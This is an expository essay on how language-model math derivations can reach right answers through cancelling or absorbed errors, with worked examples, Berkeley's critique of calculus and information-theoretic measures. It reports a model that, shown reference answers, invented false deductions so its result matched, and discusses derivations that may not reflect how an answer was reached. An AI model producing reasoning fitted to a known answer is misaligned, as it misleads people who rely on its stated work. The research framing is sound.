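# Errors that cancel and estimates that round to the right answer in language-model derivations

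## How a derivation with false steps can end in the right number

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out intermediate steps before it states an answer. These steps are the model's derivation, which much of the research literature calls a chain of thought. Steps in a derivation can be wrong even when the answer is right, and this can happen in ordinary arithmetic.

A model asked to compute 7 × 8 + 4 might write "7 × 8 = 54" and then "54 + 4 = 60". Each line contains a slip, which is a single false arithmetic, algebraic or counting step. 7 × 8 is 56, so the first slip makes the total 2 too low, and 54 + 4 is 58, so the second slip adds the 2 back. The errors cancel, and the final answer, 60, is correct.

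### Whether a value is right, and whether it follows

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a study of how language models fail at multi-step problems, represents a derivation as a graph in which each value is a node. The numbers given in the problem are source nodes, which have no incoming arrows. Every other node records an operation and has incoming arrows from the values that the operation combined. The last node holds the answer. For 7 × 8 + 4, the sources are 7, 8 and 4. A multiplication node takes in 7 and 8, and an addition node takes in the product and 4.

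There are two such graphs, the one that a correct procedure produces and the one that the model wrote. A node has the right value if it holds the same number in both graphs. A node follows from its inputs if applying the operation to the numbers the model wrote gives the number it wrote next. A reader needs only the line "54 + 4 = 60" to check whether it follows, but needs the problem and a correct solution to check whether 60 is the right value.

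Needing a correct solution for comparison can cause problems when a model uses a different method. If it works out 7 × 8 as 7 × 7 + 7, it writes a 49 that isn't in the reference graph, and Dziri and colleagues count any node missing from that graph as having an incorrect value. This rule is reasonable for their tasks, such as long multiplication by a fixed method. It is too strict when the method isn't fixed, and "the right value" then has to mean the true value of the quantity stated in the step.

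There are three kinds of faulty step. A local error is a step that gives a wrong value from right inputs, such as "7 × 8 = 54". A propagation error is a correctly executed step whose result is wrong because it starts from a wrong value. The model would have made one in the opening case if it had then written "54 + 4 = 58". Instead it wrote "54 + 4 = 60", which is a restoration error, a step that gives the right value even though that value does not follow from the step's own inputs.

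| Written step | Inputs | Follows from its inputs? | Value right? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 = 56 | right | yes | yes | fully correct |
| 7 × 8 = 54 | right | no | no | local error |
| 54 + 4 = 58 | 54 is wrong | yes | no | propagation error |
| 54 + 4 = 60 | 54 is wrong | no | yes | restoration error |
| 54 + 4 = 59 | 54 is wrong | no | no | none |

Dziri and colleagues have no name for the case in the bottom row, where a step is executed incorrectly on wrong inputs and produces a wrong value. Their local error requires correct inputs, their propagation error requires correct execution, and their restoration error requires a correct value.

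*Faith and Fate* formally defines a propagation error as a correctly executed step with at least one wrong input, whether or not the result is wrong. Wrong inputs usually do produce a wrong result, but they can also cancel. Suppose a model computes 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 by writing "6 × 7 = 44", "8 × 9 = 70" and "44 + 70 = 114". The last step correctly adds two wrong numbers and gets the right result, because 42 + 72 is also 114. This step still counts as a propagation error under the formal definition, which therefore doesn't separate errors that cancel from errors that lead to a wrong result. The narrower meaning, which requires a wrong result, is more useful here because it makes that distinction.

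*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) classifies errors differently. A step with a fault of its own, such as a miscalculation, has a native error, and a valid step that rests on a wrong premise has an accumulation error. These categories closely resemble local and propagation errors, but the paper has no category like the restoration error. Both lines of the opening case contain a miscalculation, so both have native errors, and the labels do not show that the later line reaches the right number.

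*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "restoration error" in a different sense, for a mistake that the model later corrects without saying so. Its example is a word problem about a man who has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. OpenAI's GPT-4o first writes the equation y = 2 × y, which only zero satisfies, and later writes y = 2 × 70 = 140 without comment. Under the definition in *Faith and Fate*, that later step contains no error, because 140 follows from 2 and 70, which both come from the problem. A count of silent corrections is therefore not a count of restoration errors in the table's sense.

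### Why graders look only at the answer

Final-answer grading marks a solution only by comparing its last result with a reference answer. In the procedure described in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a set of rules or a language model extracts the final answer from the text, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference. The solution containing the step "7 × 8 = 54" gets full marks because its final answer matches the reference.

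There are good reasons to mark mathematics this way, though it may seem careless. It costs almost nothing per solution and needs no human grader. It is also objective, at least where answers are plain numbers. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that researchers often use to test models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two graders with the same answer key will give the same marks.

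The alternative is step checking, which means judging whether each written step follows from what comes before it. This is slow when people do it. Wang and colleagues had annotators read solutions line by line, and randomly sampled 100 problems from each of two larger benchmarks to keep the work manageable. Language models can check steps at much lower cost, but they make errors of their own.

The effort of checking solutions matters even more in training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many solutions, a reward function scores them, and training makes solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe rewarding matches with the reference answer as the conventional approach for mathematics. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small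 model this way as their baseline, giving a solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise. They used batches of 512 for 200 training steps. Even if each item in a batch is a single solution, this one small experiment produced about 100,000 solutions, too many to mark by hand.

The method also raises scores. Shao and colleagues credit it with bringing leading models to the top of competitions that mainly grade final answers. But they argue that the reward is an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, since a right answer can come from "flawed logic or fortunate errors". The reward is also useless for proofs, which may have no final number to compare. In the opening case, the whole derivation would receive a reward of 1, including the false step "7 × 8 = 54".

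A false positive is a solution that a grader marks correct based on its final answer even though its derivation is flawed. The flaw can be of any kind, such as an unproved assumption, a missing argument, a misread theorem, or a pair of errors that cancel. False positives are therefore a much larger class than cancelling errors, and a measured rate of false positives does not give the rate of cancelling errors.

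Researchers also differ on which solutions count as false positives. Wang and colleagues list calculation errors among the flaws that make a false positive, and note that other errors may offset them. Yet they let their annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer. Mang and colleagues give such errors their own category, "outcome irrelevance", but exempt slips that the model openly corrects, as when it writes that 1 + 1 is 3, then writes "wait" and fixes the mistake. A solution with a harmless sign error could therefore count as a false positive in one study and as sound in the other.

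### Three mechanisms

Compensating errors are two or more errors whose effects on the final answer cancel. For example, a derivation that should add 42 and 72 but adds 44 and 70 still gets 114, because the first number is 2 too high and the second is 2 too low.

An absorbed error is one whose effect a later, correct operation removes. Mang and colleagues give an example in which a model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks for |x|, which is 5 in both cases. A single error can still lead to the right answer here because taking the absolute value is part of the correct solution. Rounding can also absorb an error, if a model rounds too early but the final answer needs only one decimal place.

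A coincidental approximation is an estimate without a sufficient error bound that happens to round to, or be accepted as, the exact answer. Suppose a problem asks for 3.1 × 4.9 to the nearest whole number, and a model calculates 3 × 5 = 15 and answers 15. The product is 15.19, so the answer is right. For 3.2 × 4.9, the same shortcut gives 15, but the product is 15.68, which rounds to 16. Such a derivation need not contain a false statement, since "about 15" is true in both cases, but it gives no reason to believe that the true value is close enough to 15 to round to it.

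Some graders accept any numeric answer within a set distance of the reference value, called the tolerance, which makes it easier for a derivation with false steps to pass. With a tolerance of 0.2, an answer of 15 would pass for 3.1 × 4.9, which is 15.19, even if the problem didn't ask for rounding.

Mang and colleagues put compensating and absorbed errors together under outcome irrelevance, so their count for that category doesn't show how many of each there were. The two are worth separating because compensation takes much more luck than absorption. A solution that takes the absolute value of x absorbs any error that only flips the sign of x. A slip of 2 in a sum is compensated only if something else in the sum is off by exactly 2 in the other direction.

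To tell whether a later step absorbs an error or a second error cancels it, one can keep the wrong value, do everything after it correctly, and look at the result. Carrying −5 through gives |−5| = 5, which is still right, so the later operation absorbs the error. Carrying 54 through gives 58, which is wrong, so the answer in the opening case is right only because the written addition is false too. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) used this check for a related purpose in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They altered numbers in sound derivations to see whether models would recover, and they confirmed by hand that each altered number would have changed the final answer if the model had carried it through.

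### What the two lines cannot show

In all three mechanisms, the number comes from the written steps, even though they are flawed. A model that invents a derivation for a recalled answer instead starts from a number it already has, from memory or from a hint in the prompt, and the steps play no part in producing it. Mang and colleagues describe one such solution, where a wrong equation gives x = −827 and the very next step states the correct x = 73.

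The derivation containing "54 + 4 = 60" fits the definition of compensating errors, since it has two slips whose effects cancel. But the error in the second line, which restores the correct value, is also what one would expect if the model had that value all along. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, discuss a similar pattern in a problem about a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The derivation gives the longest side as 16 instead of 13, but later adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the correct perimeter, 30. Using 16 would have given 33, and Barez and colleagues infer that the answer came from computation that the text does not contain.

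That is a plausible reading of the triangle, where the correct 13 follows the wrong 16, but it is only one of two readings of the opening case. Perhaps the model internally computed 56, or went directly to 60, and the 54 was a misprint that didn't affect the next step. Or the model may have got 7 × 8 wrong, used the 54, and then made an addition error that happened to cancel the first. If the model had written "54, no, 56", the text would at least have recorded a correction. A careful reader can see that the arithmetic in the two lines is wrong, but can't tell which explanation is right, because both would produce the same text.

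## How two slips cancel: signs, factors, sums and counts

Later steps can change the size of an error. In 7 × 8 + 4, writing 54 instead of 56 for the product makes the answer 2 too low, and a slip of +2 in the addition cancels the error. In 3 × (7 × 8) + 4, multiplying by 3 triples the same error to 6, so a slip of +2 in the addition still leaves the answer 4 too low.

### The general condition

Suppose the answer is a function f(s₁, …, sₙ) of the values that n steps produce. Let δᵢ be the error that step i adds by itself, not counting anything it inherits from earlier steps. Small errors change the answer by approximately

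Σ (∂f/∂sᵢ) δᵢ

and the right answer survives, to first order, when this sum is zero. The partial derivative ∂f/∂sᵢ is the weight of a step: how far the answer moves for each unit of error in that step if everything after it is correct. A step with zero weight can absorb a slip without any help from a second one.

Equal and opposite slips in a sum cancel only if they have equal weights. Three notebooks at 14 and five pens at 9 cost 3 × 14 + 5 × 9 = 87. If a model makes the notebook price 2 too high and the pen price 2 too low, it gets 3 × 16 + 5 × 7 = 83. The slips would cancel if, for example, the notebook price were 5 too high and the pen price 3 too low, since 3 × 19 + 5 × 6 = 87.

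The condition is exact for a sum like this, however large the slips are, but only approximate for a product. For example, 40 × 25 is 1,000, but raising the first number by 10% and lowering the second by 10% gives 44 × 22.5 = 990. The first-order effects cancel, but a 1% error remains, and a grader looking for the exact integer would reject the answer. Slips in a product cancel exactly only if they multiply the answer by reciprocal amounts, as in 50 × 20, where the first number is 5/4 of its true value and the second is 4/5.

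### Signs

Sign slips cancel easily because the sign of an answer has only two possible values. For example, the area under the curve sin x between 0 and π is −cos π + cos 0 = 2, because the antiderivative of sin x is −cos x. A model that drops the minus sign and uses cos x would get cos π − cos 0 = −2. If it also subtracts the endpoint values in the wrong order, it gets cos 0 − cos π = 2, which is the right area, although either slip alone would give −2.

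It is easy to calculate how often this would happen by chance. Suppose each of n steps can flip the sign of the whole answer, independently, with probability p. The sign comes out right if the number of flips is even. The expression ((1 − p) + p)ⁿ, which equals 1, adds up the probabilities of all possible numbers of flips. The expression ((1 − p) − p)ⁿ adds up the same probabilities but with a minus sign on the odd numbers. Averaging the two leaves only the even numbers, so the probability of an even number of flips is [1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ]/2. This includes derivations with no flips at all, which have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of a right sign despite at least one flip is therefore

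[1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ]/2 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 20 steps and a 1% chance of a sign flip at each, 83.4% of derivations end with the right sign and 81.8% contain no flips. The flips therefore cancel in about 1.6% of all derivations. About 18.2% of derivations contain at least one flip, so 8.7% of those end with the right sign.

| Steps | Chance of a flip at each step | Derivations whose flips cancel | Share of derivations with any flip |
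|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 1% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 5% | 20.2% | 31.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 20.0% | 31.6% |

When flips are rare, nearly all cancellation comes from pairs, and the share of derivations with a cancelling pair is roughly (np)²/2. A model that makes a tenth as many sign slips will therefore have about a hundredth as many cancelling pairs. Cancellation is more common in longer derivations, as the last row shows.

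A model that miscounts its steps can also reach the right answer if the miscount preserves parity. Mang and colleagues describe a problem in which each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. The model had to find the starting point from the point after six rounds, (−7, −1). It treated each of the three operations as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because each round sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and two rounds return any point to where it started. Undoing any even number of rounds would have worked, but nothing in the derivation suggests that the model had noticed this.

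The parity formula fails when a sign slip affects only one term of a sum. Giving a term t the wrong sign changes the total by 2t, so two such slips cancel only if the terms, with their correct signs, sum to zero. In a problem from the MAA's American Mathematics Competitions, a set of school contests, a student called Lucky Larry ignores the parentheses in an expression, adds and subtracts correctly, and gets the right result by coincidence. This can happen with a − (b − (c − (d + e))). If a to e are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, the correct value is −5, and without the parentheses 1 − 2 − 3 − 4 + 3 is also −5.

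Without its parentheses, this expression has the wrong sign on c and on e. The two slips cancel because c and e are both 3. If e were a random digit from 1 to 9, they would cancel 1 time in 9, whereas flipping the sign of the whole expression twice always cancels. Both wrong signs come from the missing parentheses, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would be a mistake.

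### Factors

A model can also leave out two factors that cancel. Suppose it has to find the height of a right triangle with sides 6, 8 and 10, measured from the longest side. The area is ½ × 6 × 8 = 24, and the height is 2 × 24 ÷ 10 = 4.8. A model that leaves out the ½ gets an area of 48. If it then leaves out the 2 as well, it still gets the correct height, 48 ÷ 10 = 4.8. In the instructions for their automatic judge, Mang and colleagues mention a similar pair of errors, in which a solution introduces an extra denominator and later omits it.

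The chance that two factor slips cancel depends on how many different factors a model is likely to drop or add. If every slip either doubles or halves the answer, with equal probability, two independent slips cancel half the time. If each slip is equally likely to multiply the answer by 2, 3, 5 or one of their reciprocals, they cancel one time in six.

A factor can cancel from a fraction without either count being a slip. For example, the probability that two cards from a standard pack are both aces is 1/221, because 6 of the 1,326 possible pairs are pairs of aces. A model could instead count ordered pairs, which gives 12 out of 2,652, and again 1/221. Both counts are twice as large, but the method is valid because every ordered pair is equally likely. Counting order only in the numerator would be an error, since 12/1,326 is twice the right probability.

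A checker could easily mistake this convention for a pair of compensating errors. *Faith and Fate* treats any value missing from the reference derivation as wrong, so 12 and 2,652 would both count as incorrect if the reference solution used unordered pairs. A checker can tell the convention from a slip by how the count is described. Twelve is the correct number of ordered pairs of aces, but it is a slip if given as the number of ways to choose two aces, ignoring order.

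### Sums and counts

In a sum, two slips with the same weight cancel only if they are equal in size and opposite in sign. Suppose the slips are independent, have the same weight, and are each equally likely to be any nonzero whole number from −9 to 9. Exactly one of the 18 possible second slips cancels any given first slip, so the two cancel 1 time in 18, or about 5.6% of the time.

This number depends heavily on assuming that all sizes are equally likely. If half of all slips were off by one, in either direction, and the rest were spread evenly over the other 16 values, two slips would cancel about 1 time in 7. If the slips instead fell on random columns of three-digit numbers, a units slip could not cancel a tens slip, and the rate would drop to 1 in 54.

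Most derivations with a slip have only one, so slips in a sum cancel even less often. If a derivation has 20 steps with a 1% chance of a slip at each, and slips are spread evenly over the 18 values, about 0.09% of all derivations would contain slips that cancel. That is about 1 in 200 of the derivations with any slip, compared with 1 in 11 for flips of the overall sign.

Slips in counting problems have different weights, because some quantities are added and others subtracted. For example, to count the integers from 1 to 30 that are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, we first add the 15 multiples of 2, the 10 multiples of 3 and the 6 multiples of 5. The total is 31, but this counts some numbers more than once. Five numbers are multiples of both 2 and 3, three of both 2 and 5, and two of both 3 and 5, so we subtract 10. The number 30 is a multiple of all three, so it has been added three times and subtracted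 three times, and we add it back once. The answer is 31 − 10 + 1 = 22.

Suppose the model counts 15 as a multiple of both 3 and 5 but leaves out 30. It then subtracts 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 instead of 10. If it also fails to add back the number divisible by all three, it writes 31 − 9 = 22. Both slips undercount by 1, but they cancel because the pairwise overlaps are subtracted and the triple overlap is added.

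The two slips cancel only if the model leaves 30 out of exactly one pairwise overlap and out of the triple overlap. A single oversight, such as omitting 30 throughout, doesn't explain both slips, because the model would then have subtracted 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 for the three pairwise overlaps and got 24.

The match also depends on where the range ends. From 1 to 60, the correct count is 62 − 20 + 2 = 44. If the model again counts one too few multiples of both 3 and 5 and omits the triple overlap, it gets 62 − 19 = 43. The slip of 1 no longer makes up for the omission, because this range has two multiples of 30 to add back.

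### How independent the slips are

All of these rates assume that one slip makes another no more or less likely. Some evidence from simple arithmetic supports this. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examines a type of carrying mistake that it calls a close carry error. It assumes that a model fails at each such carry independently with the same probability p, so a problem with n such carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The typical problem in this test was 75 digits long, and about a fifth of its columns produced a close carry. With p set to match each language model's overall error rate, the assumption often predicted well how many carries the model would get right before its first mistake. The fit was not perfect overall, but it was especially close for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

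That comparison ends at the first mistake, so it doesn't cover cancellation, which depends on what happens afterward. A derivation in words also gives the model more chances to react to what it has already written.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) has an example where the later slips were clearly not independent. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a specialised mathematics model, had to write corrected versions of students' wrong solutions. It often kept the student's first error and then made false deductions so that the final answer matched the reference. In one case it wrote several contradictory values for x.

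The study let models see the reference solution, so it does not show how often this happens when a model solves a problem unaided. It does show that a model can produce a second error to cancel the first, and the 1-in-18 rate does not apply to such a derivation. A model that already has the answer in some form could do the same without a reference solution, which would make cancelling pairs much more common than chance predicts.

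### Errors that always cancel

In the triangle example, a model might consistently use base × height as the area of a triangle. It would write 6 × 8 = 48, then 48 = 10 × height, and get 4.8. This works for every right triangle because both uses of the formula omit the ½. The cancellation is systematic, meaning that it follows from the structure of the problem. In the counting example it was accidental, since it depended on the range ending between 30 and 59. One can usually tell which kind it is by repeating the same slips with different numbers and checking whether they still cancel.

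The philosopher George Berkeley argued in *The Analyst* (1734) that the calculus of Newton and Leibniz relied on errors that systematically cancelled. He did not dispute the results, but he objected to how mathematicians reached them. They supposed that a quantity grows by a tiny increment, calculated with that increment, and then threw part of it away. Berkeley rejected the argument that the methods must be sound because the conclusions were true, since a false premise or a bad inference can also lead to a true conclusion.

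Berkeley's main example is the parabola y² = px. The tangent at a point (x, y), extended back, meets the horizontal axis. The subtangent is the distance along the axis from that intersection to the point directly below (x, y), and its true length is 2x. The method Berkeley criticised finds this length in two steps, and he says each contains an error.

1. Let x grow by dx, and let dy be the amount by which the curve rises. The method treats this piece of the curve as if it were part of the tangent, and similar triangles then give a subtangent of y·dx/dy. But the tangent rises slightly more than the curve, by an amount that Berkeley calls z. The right expression is y·dx/(dy + z), so the method's divisor is too small by z.
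2. The method then replaces dy using the rule 2y·dy = p·dx, which gives dy = p·dx/(2y). But putting the increased values into the equation of the curve gives 2y·dy + dy² = p·dx. The rule leaves out dy², which makes its value for dy too large by dy²/(2y).

Berkeley shows that z is exactly dy²/(2y), so the second error adds to the divisor what the first left out. The method gives y·dx ÷ (p·dx/(2y)) = 2y²/p, which equals 2x because y² = px.

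The errors cancel even when the increment is large. On the parabola y² = 4x, take the point (4, 4), where the subtangent is 8, and let x grow by 5. The curve rises from 4 to 6, so dy is 2. The tangent rises by 2.5, so z is 0.5, and the rule in the second step also gives 2.5.

| Errors made | Divisor | Subtangent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 20 ÷ 2.5 = 8 |
| First only | 2 | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 |
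| Second only | 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 | 20 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.67 |
| Both | 2.5 | 20 ÷ 2.5 = 8 |

Berkeley makes the same point when he says that the errors cancel for an increment "a Foot or a Yard long" as well as for the smallest one. So the negligible size of the discarded quantity can't explain why the answer is right. He says the mathematician arrives "though not at Science, yet at Truth", meaning that the answer is true but the reasoning doesn't establish it.

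Berkeley's proof needs the true tangent to find z, and he takes it from a theorem about parabolas by the ancient Greek geometer Apollonius. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) calls this circular, since the problem was to find the tangent. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) repeats the objection.

The circularity objection works against treating Berkeley's argument as a new way to find tangents. It does less damage to the claim that two errors cancel, because anyone who wants to show that a wrong derivation reached the right answer has to get the right answer from somewhere else. But the circularity does mean that a person using the method couldn't have relied on Berkeley's explanation to know in advance that the errors would cancel.

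A better reply is that the derivation may contain no errors. If dy means the rise of the tangent throughout, then y·dx/dy is exactly the subtangent and 2y·dy = p·dx is exactly true. The two errors appear only if dy means the rise of the curve. Similarly, in the card example, 12 is right for ordered pairs and wrong for unordered ones. When the errors in a derivation always cancel, it is worth checking whether a different definition would make every step true.

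Berkeley allowed that some apparent errors are legitimate. In another example, the area under a curve up to x is x², and the problem is to find the curve's height y. If x grows by o, equating two expressions for the extra area and dividing by o gives 2x + o = y + qo, where qo² is the part of the extra area above a rectangle of height y. The usual method discards the terms containing o and gets y = 2x. Berkeley points out that q is 1 here, so the discarded terms are equal, and subtracting equal amounts from both sides of an equation is valid.

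Berkeley draws a general rule from cases like these. Neglecting a quantity can lead to a right conclusion only if a second error makes up for it, or if equal quantities cancel within one side of an equation or are removed from both sides. This is close to the condition that the weighted errors add up to zero, but it leaves out steps with zero weight. Berkeley holds that any real error in the premises produces a proportional error in the conclusion. That is true of the parabola, but not of a problem that asks for |x|, where a wrong sign on x doesn't change the answer.

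### One invalid step that happens to work

A derivation can also reach the right number through a single invalid operation. The standard example is simplifying 16/64 by crossing out both 6s, which leaves 1/4, the correct value. Crossing out the 7s in 17/74 also leaves 1/4, but 17/74 is about 0.23. Mang and colleagues use 16/64 to illustrate a category they call numerical coincidence.

To find out how often this works, write the numerator as 10a + b and the denominator as 10b + c, where a, b and c are digits from 1 to 9. Crossing out b gives the right value if

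(10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c.

Multiplying out gives 10ac + bc = 10ab + ac, or 9ac + bc = 10ab. This rearranges to b(c − a) = 9a(b − c), so b(c − a) must be a multiple of 9. If a and c are equal, b must equal them, which gives trivial cases such as 11/11. Otherwise c − a is a nonzero integer between −8 and 8, so it isn't divisible by 9. Then b must be divisible by 3, so it is 3, 6 or 9.

- If b = 9, then c = 10a/(a + 1). Apart from the trivial case, this is a whole number only for a = 1 and a = 4, which give 19/95 and 49/98.
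- If b = 6, then c = 20a/(3a + 2). This works for a = 1 and a = 2, which give 16/64 and 26/65.
- If b = 3, then c = 10a/(3a + 1), which is never a whole number except in the trivial case.

There are 9³ = 729 ways to choose the three digits, and 9 of them are trivial. Only 4 of the other 720 fractions give the right result, or 1 in 180. If the fraction has to be less than 1, the rate is 4 in 360, or 1 in 90.

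The four fractions come in pairs. *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a known rule that turns one solution into another by replacing the digits a, b, c with b − c, b, b − a. It turns 16/64 into 26/65 and 19/95 into 49/98. The paper also shows that repeating the middle digit makes longer examples, such as 166/664, which still equals 1/4.

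The trick depends on the base in which the numbers are written. Saha and colleagues prove that no solutions of the kind they study exist in a prime base. For two-digit fractions in base B, the condition is (aB + b)c = a(bB + c), so c(b − a) must be a multiple of B. If B is prime, it has to divide c or b − a. Both are smaller than B in absolute value and c isn't zero, so a must equal b, and the condition then makes c equal to them as well.

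The rate of 1 in 180 applies to a fraction picked at random from all those with digits in the right places, but fractions in real problems aren't picked that way. In his foreword to Ekhad (2017), *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story about a probability course for engineers in which the answer to a problem was 16/64. Fractions with powers of 2 are common in probability, so a model that crossed out digits might get the right answer more often there than the calculation suggests.

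Grading only the answer gives full credit for this. *But I Got the Right Answer* mentions a mathematics instructor who would give full credit even after seeing the crossed-out digits, because the answer was right. A model's derivation may contain only the line "16/64 = 1/4", which is true, so a reader can't tell whether the model divided both numbers by 16 or crossed out the 6s.

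## How later operations and answer formats remove an error

A later step can remove a single error because many valid operations give the same result for different inputs. Clark and Hierons (2011) call this a collision in *Squeeziness*, a paper about software testing. Two different inputs t and t′ collide under a function f if f(t) = f(t′), so an error disappears when the wrong value collides with the right one.

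The weights used above for cancelling slips describe only small errors, so they don't predict this. Near x = 5, the weight of x in |x| is 1, so an error of 0.1 in x changes the answer by 0.1. But x = −5 is off by 10 and still gives the right answer.

### Operations that give the same result for different inputs

Taking the absolute value removes only sign errors, because two different numbers have the same absolute value only when one is the negative of the other. Squaring does the same, since 5 and −5 both give 25. But squaring removes the error only if it is applied directly to the value with the wrong sign. If the problem asks for (x + 1)², using x = −5 instead of x = 5 gives 16 instead of 36.

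Taking a maximum removes any underestimate of a smaller value, but it removes an overestimate only if the overestimate does not exceed the largest value. Suppose a problem asks for the largest of 7 × 8, 60 and 5 × 9. A model that writes 54 or 12 for 7 × 8 still answers 60, but one that writes 65 would answer 65.

Taking a remainder removes any error that is a multiple of the divisor. Clark and Hierons give the example of a short program that should add 2 to a number x and then, if the result is positive, take the remainder on division by 4. The faulty version multiplies x by 3 instead of adding 2. For x = 3 it gets 9 instead of 5, but both leave a remainder of 1. The wrong value exceeds the right one by 3x − (x + 2) = 2(x − 1), which is a multiple of 4 whenever x is odd. For positive x, the fault therefore changes the output exactly when x is even. Similarly, the answer to the reflection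 problem in the last section depended only on the remainder when the number of rounds was divided by 2.

Multiplying by zero removes any error in the other factor. To find the value of (x − 3)(x² + 7x + 5) + 4 at x = 3, a model might work out the second bracket as 37 instead of 35, but the first bracket is zero, so the answer is still 4. Subtraction can also remove an error when both quantities contain the same wrong term. If a shop has fixed costs of 7 × 8 each month and takes in 100 in May and 130 in June, its profit rises by 30. A model that puts the costs at 54 instead of 56 gets both profits wrong, but the rise is still 76 − 46 = 30.

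Small losses of information can also add up. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) examines programs made of deeply nested functions. Each function can lose some information about its inputs, and after enough of them an inner part of the program may always give the same output. The inputs to that part then cannot affect the program's result.

Some slips don't affect the answer because no later step uses them. In one solution that Mang and colleagues print, a model correctly solves the reflection problem and then checks its answer by running the process forward. During the check it writes (7, 1) for the third point instead of (7, 3), but by then it has already reached its answer.

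An error that one step removes can still affect the answer if the derivation uses the wrong value again. If x is 5, writing −5 instead doesn't change |x|, but it changes |x| + 2x from 15 to −5.

### Answer formats

The last many-to-one operation may come from the problem's answer format. AIME answers must be whole numbers, so a problem whose natural answer is a fraction m/n in lowest terms may ask for m + n instead. Suppose the right probability is 7/22 and a model gets 9/20. These are about 0.32 and 0.45, but 7 + 22 and 9 + 20 both equal 29.

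This example comes from the instructions that Mang and colleagues gave their automatic judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They present it as a typical symptom of numerical coincidence, in which wrong logic and wrong calculations lead to 9/20. They don't state the underlying problem, so a reader can't trace how 9/20 arose. The final step still fits the definition of absorption, because the addition is right even though the fraction is wrong.

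The same instructions also mention m + n under outcome irrelevance, for cases where the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. A model that inverted the fraction and got 22/7 would also answer 29. Two wrong fractions that give the right answer for the same reason could therefore be put in different categories.

Fourteen fractions between 0 and 1, from 1/28 to 14/15, are in lowest terms and have a numerator and denominator that add up to 29. Even so, a wrong fraction usually has a different sum from the correct one. Suppose a probability problem has 12 equally likely outcomes, of which between 1 and 11 are favourable. Counts of 3 and 8 give 1/4 and 2/3, which both have a sum of 5. Counts of 2 and 9 give 1/6 and 3/4, which both have a sum of 7. No other two counts give the same sum, so 2 of the 55 possible pairs match, or 3.6%.

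Asking only for the last digit of a number can hide many errors. One contest problem that Mang and colleagues used describes a triangular array of numbers and asks for the units digit of the sum of row 2023. The sum of row n is 2ⁿ − n, so the sum of row 2023 has 609 digits, and the answer is only the last one. The last digit of 2ⁿ repeats every 4 rows and that of n every 10, so the units digit of the sum repeats every 20. A model that used row 2003 by mistake would still get the right answer, 5.

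A yes-or-no format can hide an error because different results can give the same answer. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses a program with the same fault as the one above. For x = 4 it returns 0 instead of 2, so a test on that input exposes the fault. If the program reported only whether the result was at least zero, the correct and faulty versions would both return "true".

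### Squeeziness

Clark and Hierons measure how much a function can hide by how much information it loses. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a random quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If X has N equally likely values, this is log₂ N. The squeeziness of a function is the entropy that disappears between its input and its output:

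Sq(f) = H(input) − H(output).

A function without collisions has a squeeziness of zero.

Suppose a number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, and the problem asks only for its last digit. The input has log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits of entropy. The ten possible last digits are equally likely, so the output has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. The squeeziness is the difference, about 6.64 bits. Now suppose a model gets the number wrong, and its wrong value is equally likely to be any of the other 999. Of those, 99 have the right last digit, so the model's answer is still right about 1 time in 10.

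The chance of a match depends on more than the number of bits lost. Dropping the last two digits of a number from 0 to 99,999 also loses 6.64 bits, because 100 inputs share each output. But 1,000 outputs remain, so a random wrong value matches only about 1 time in 1,000. Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019), in *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation*, recognised this limitation and proposed dividing the loss by the entropy of the input. Normalised squeeziness is 0.67 for the last digit and 0.40 for dropping two digits, which correctly ranks the last digit as more likely to match.

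They tested both measures on simulated functions with input sets of different sizes. In their first experiment, plain squeeziness had little or no correlation with the probability of a collision, while the normalised measure had a correlation above 0.99. In a second experiment that varied the functions more, the correlations were about 0.6 for plain squeeziness and 0.95 for the normalised measure. Patel, Hierons and Clark (2021) extended the work to real programs, using small artificial faults to estimate how often an error fails to reach the output. They found a strong rank correlation between this estimate and the normalised squeeziness of the whole program.

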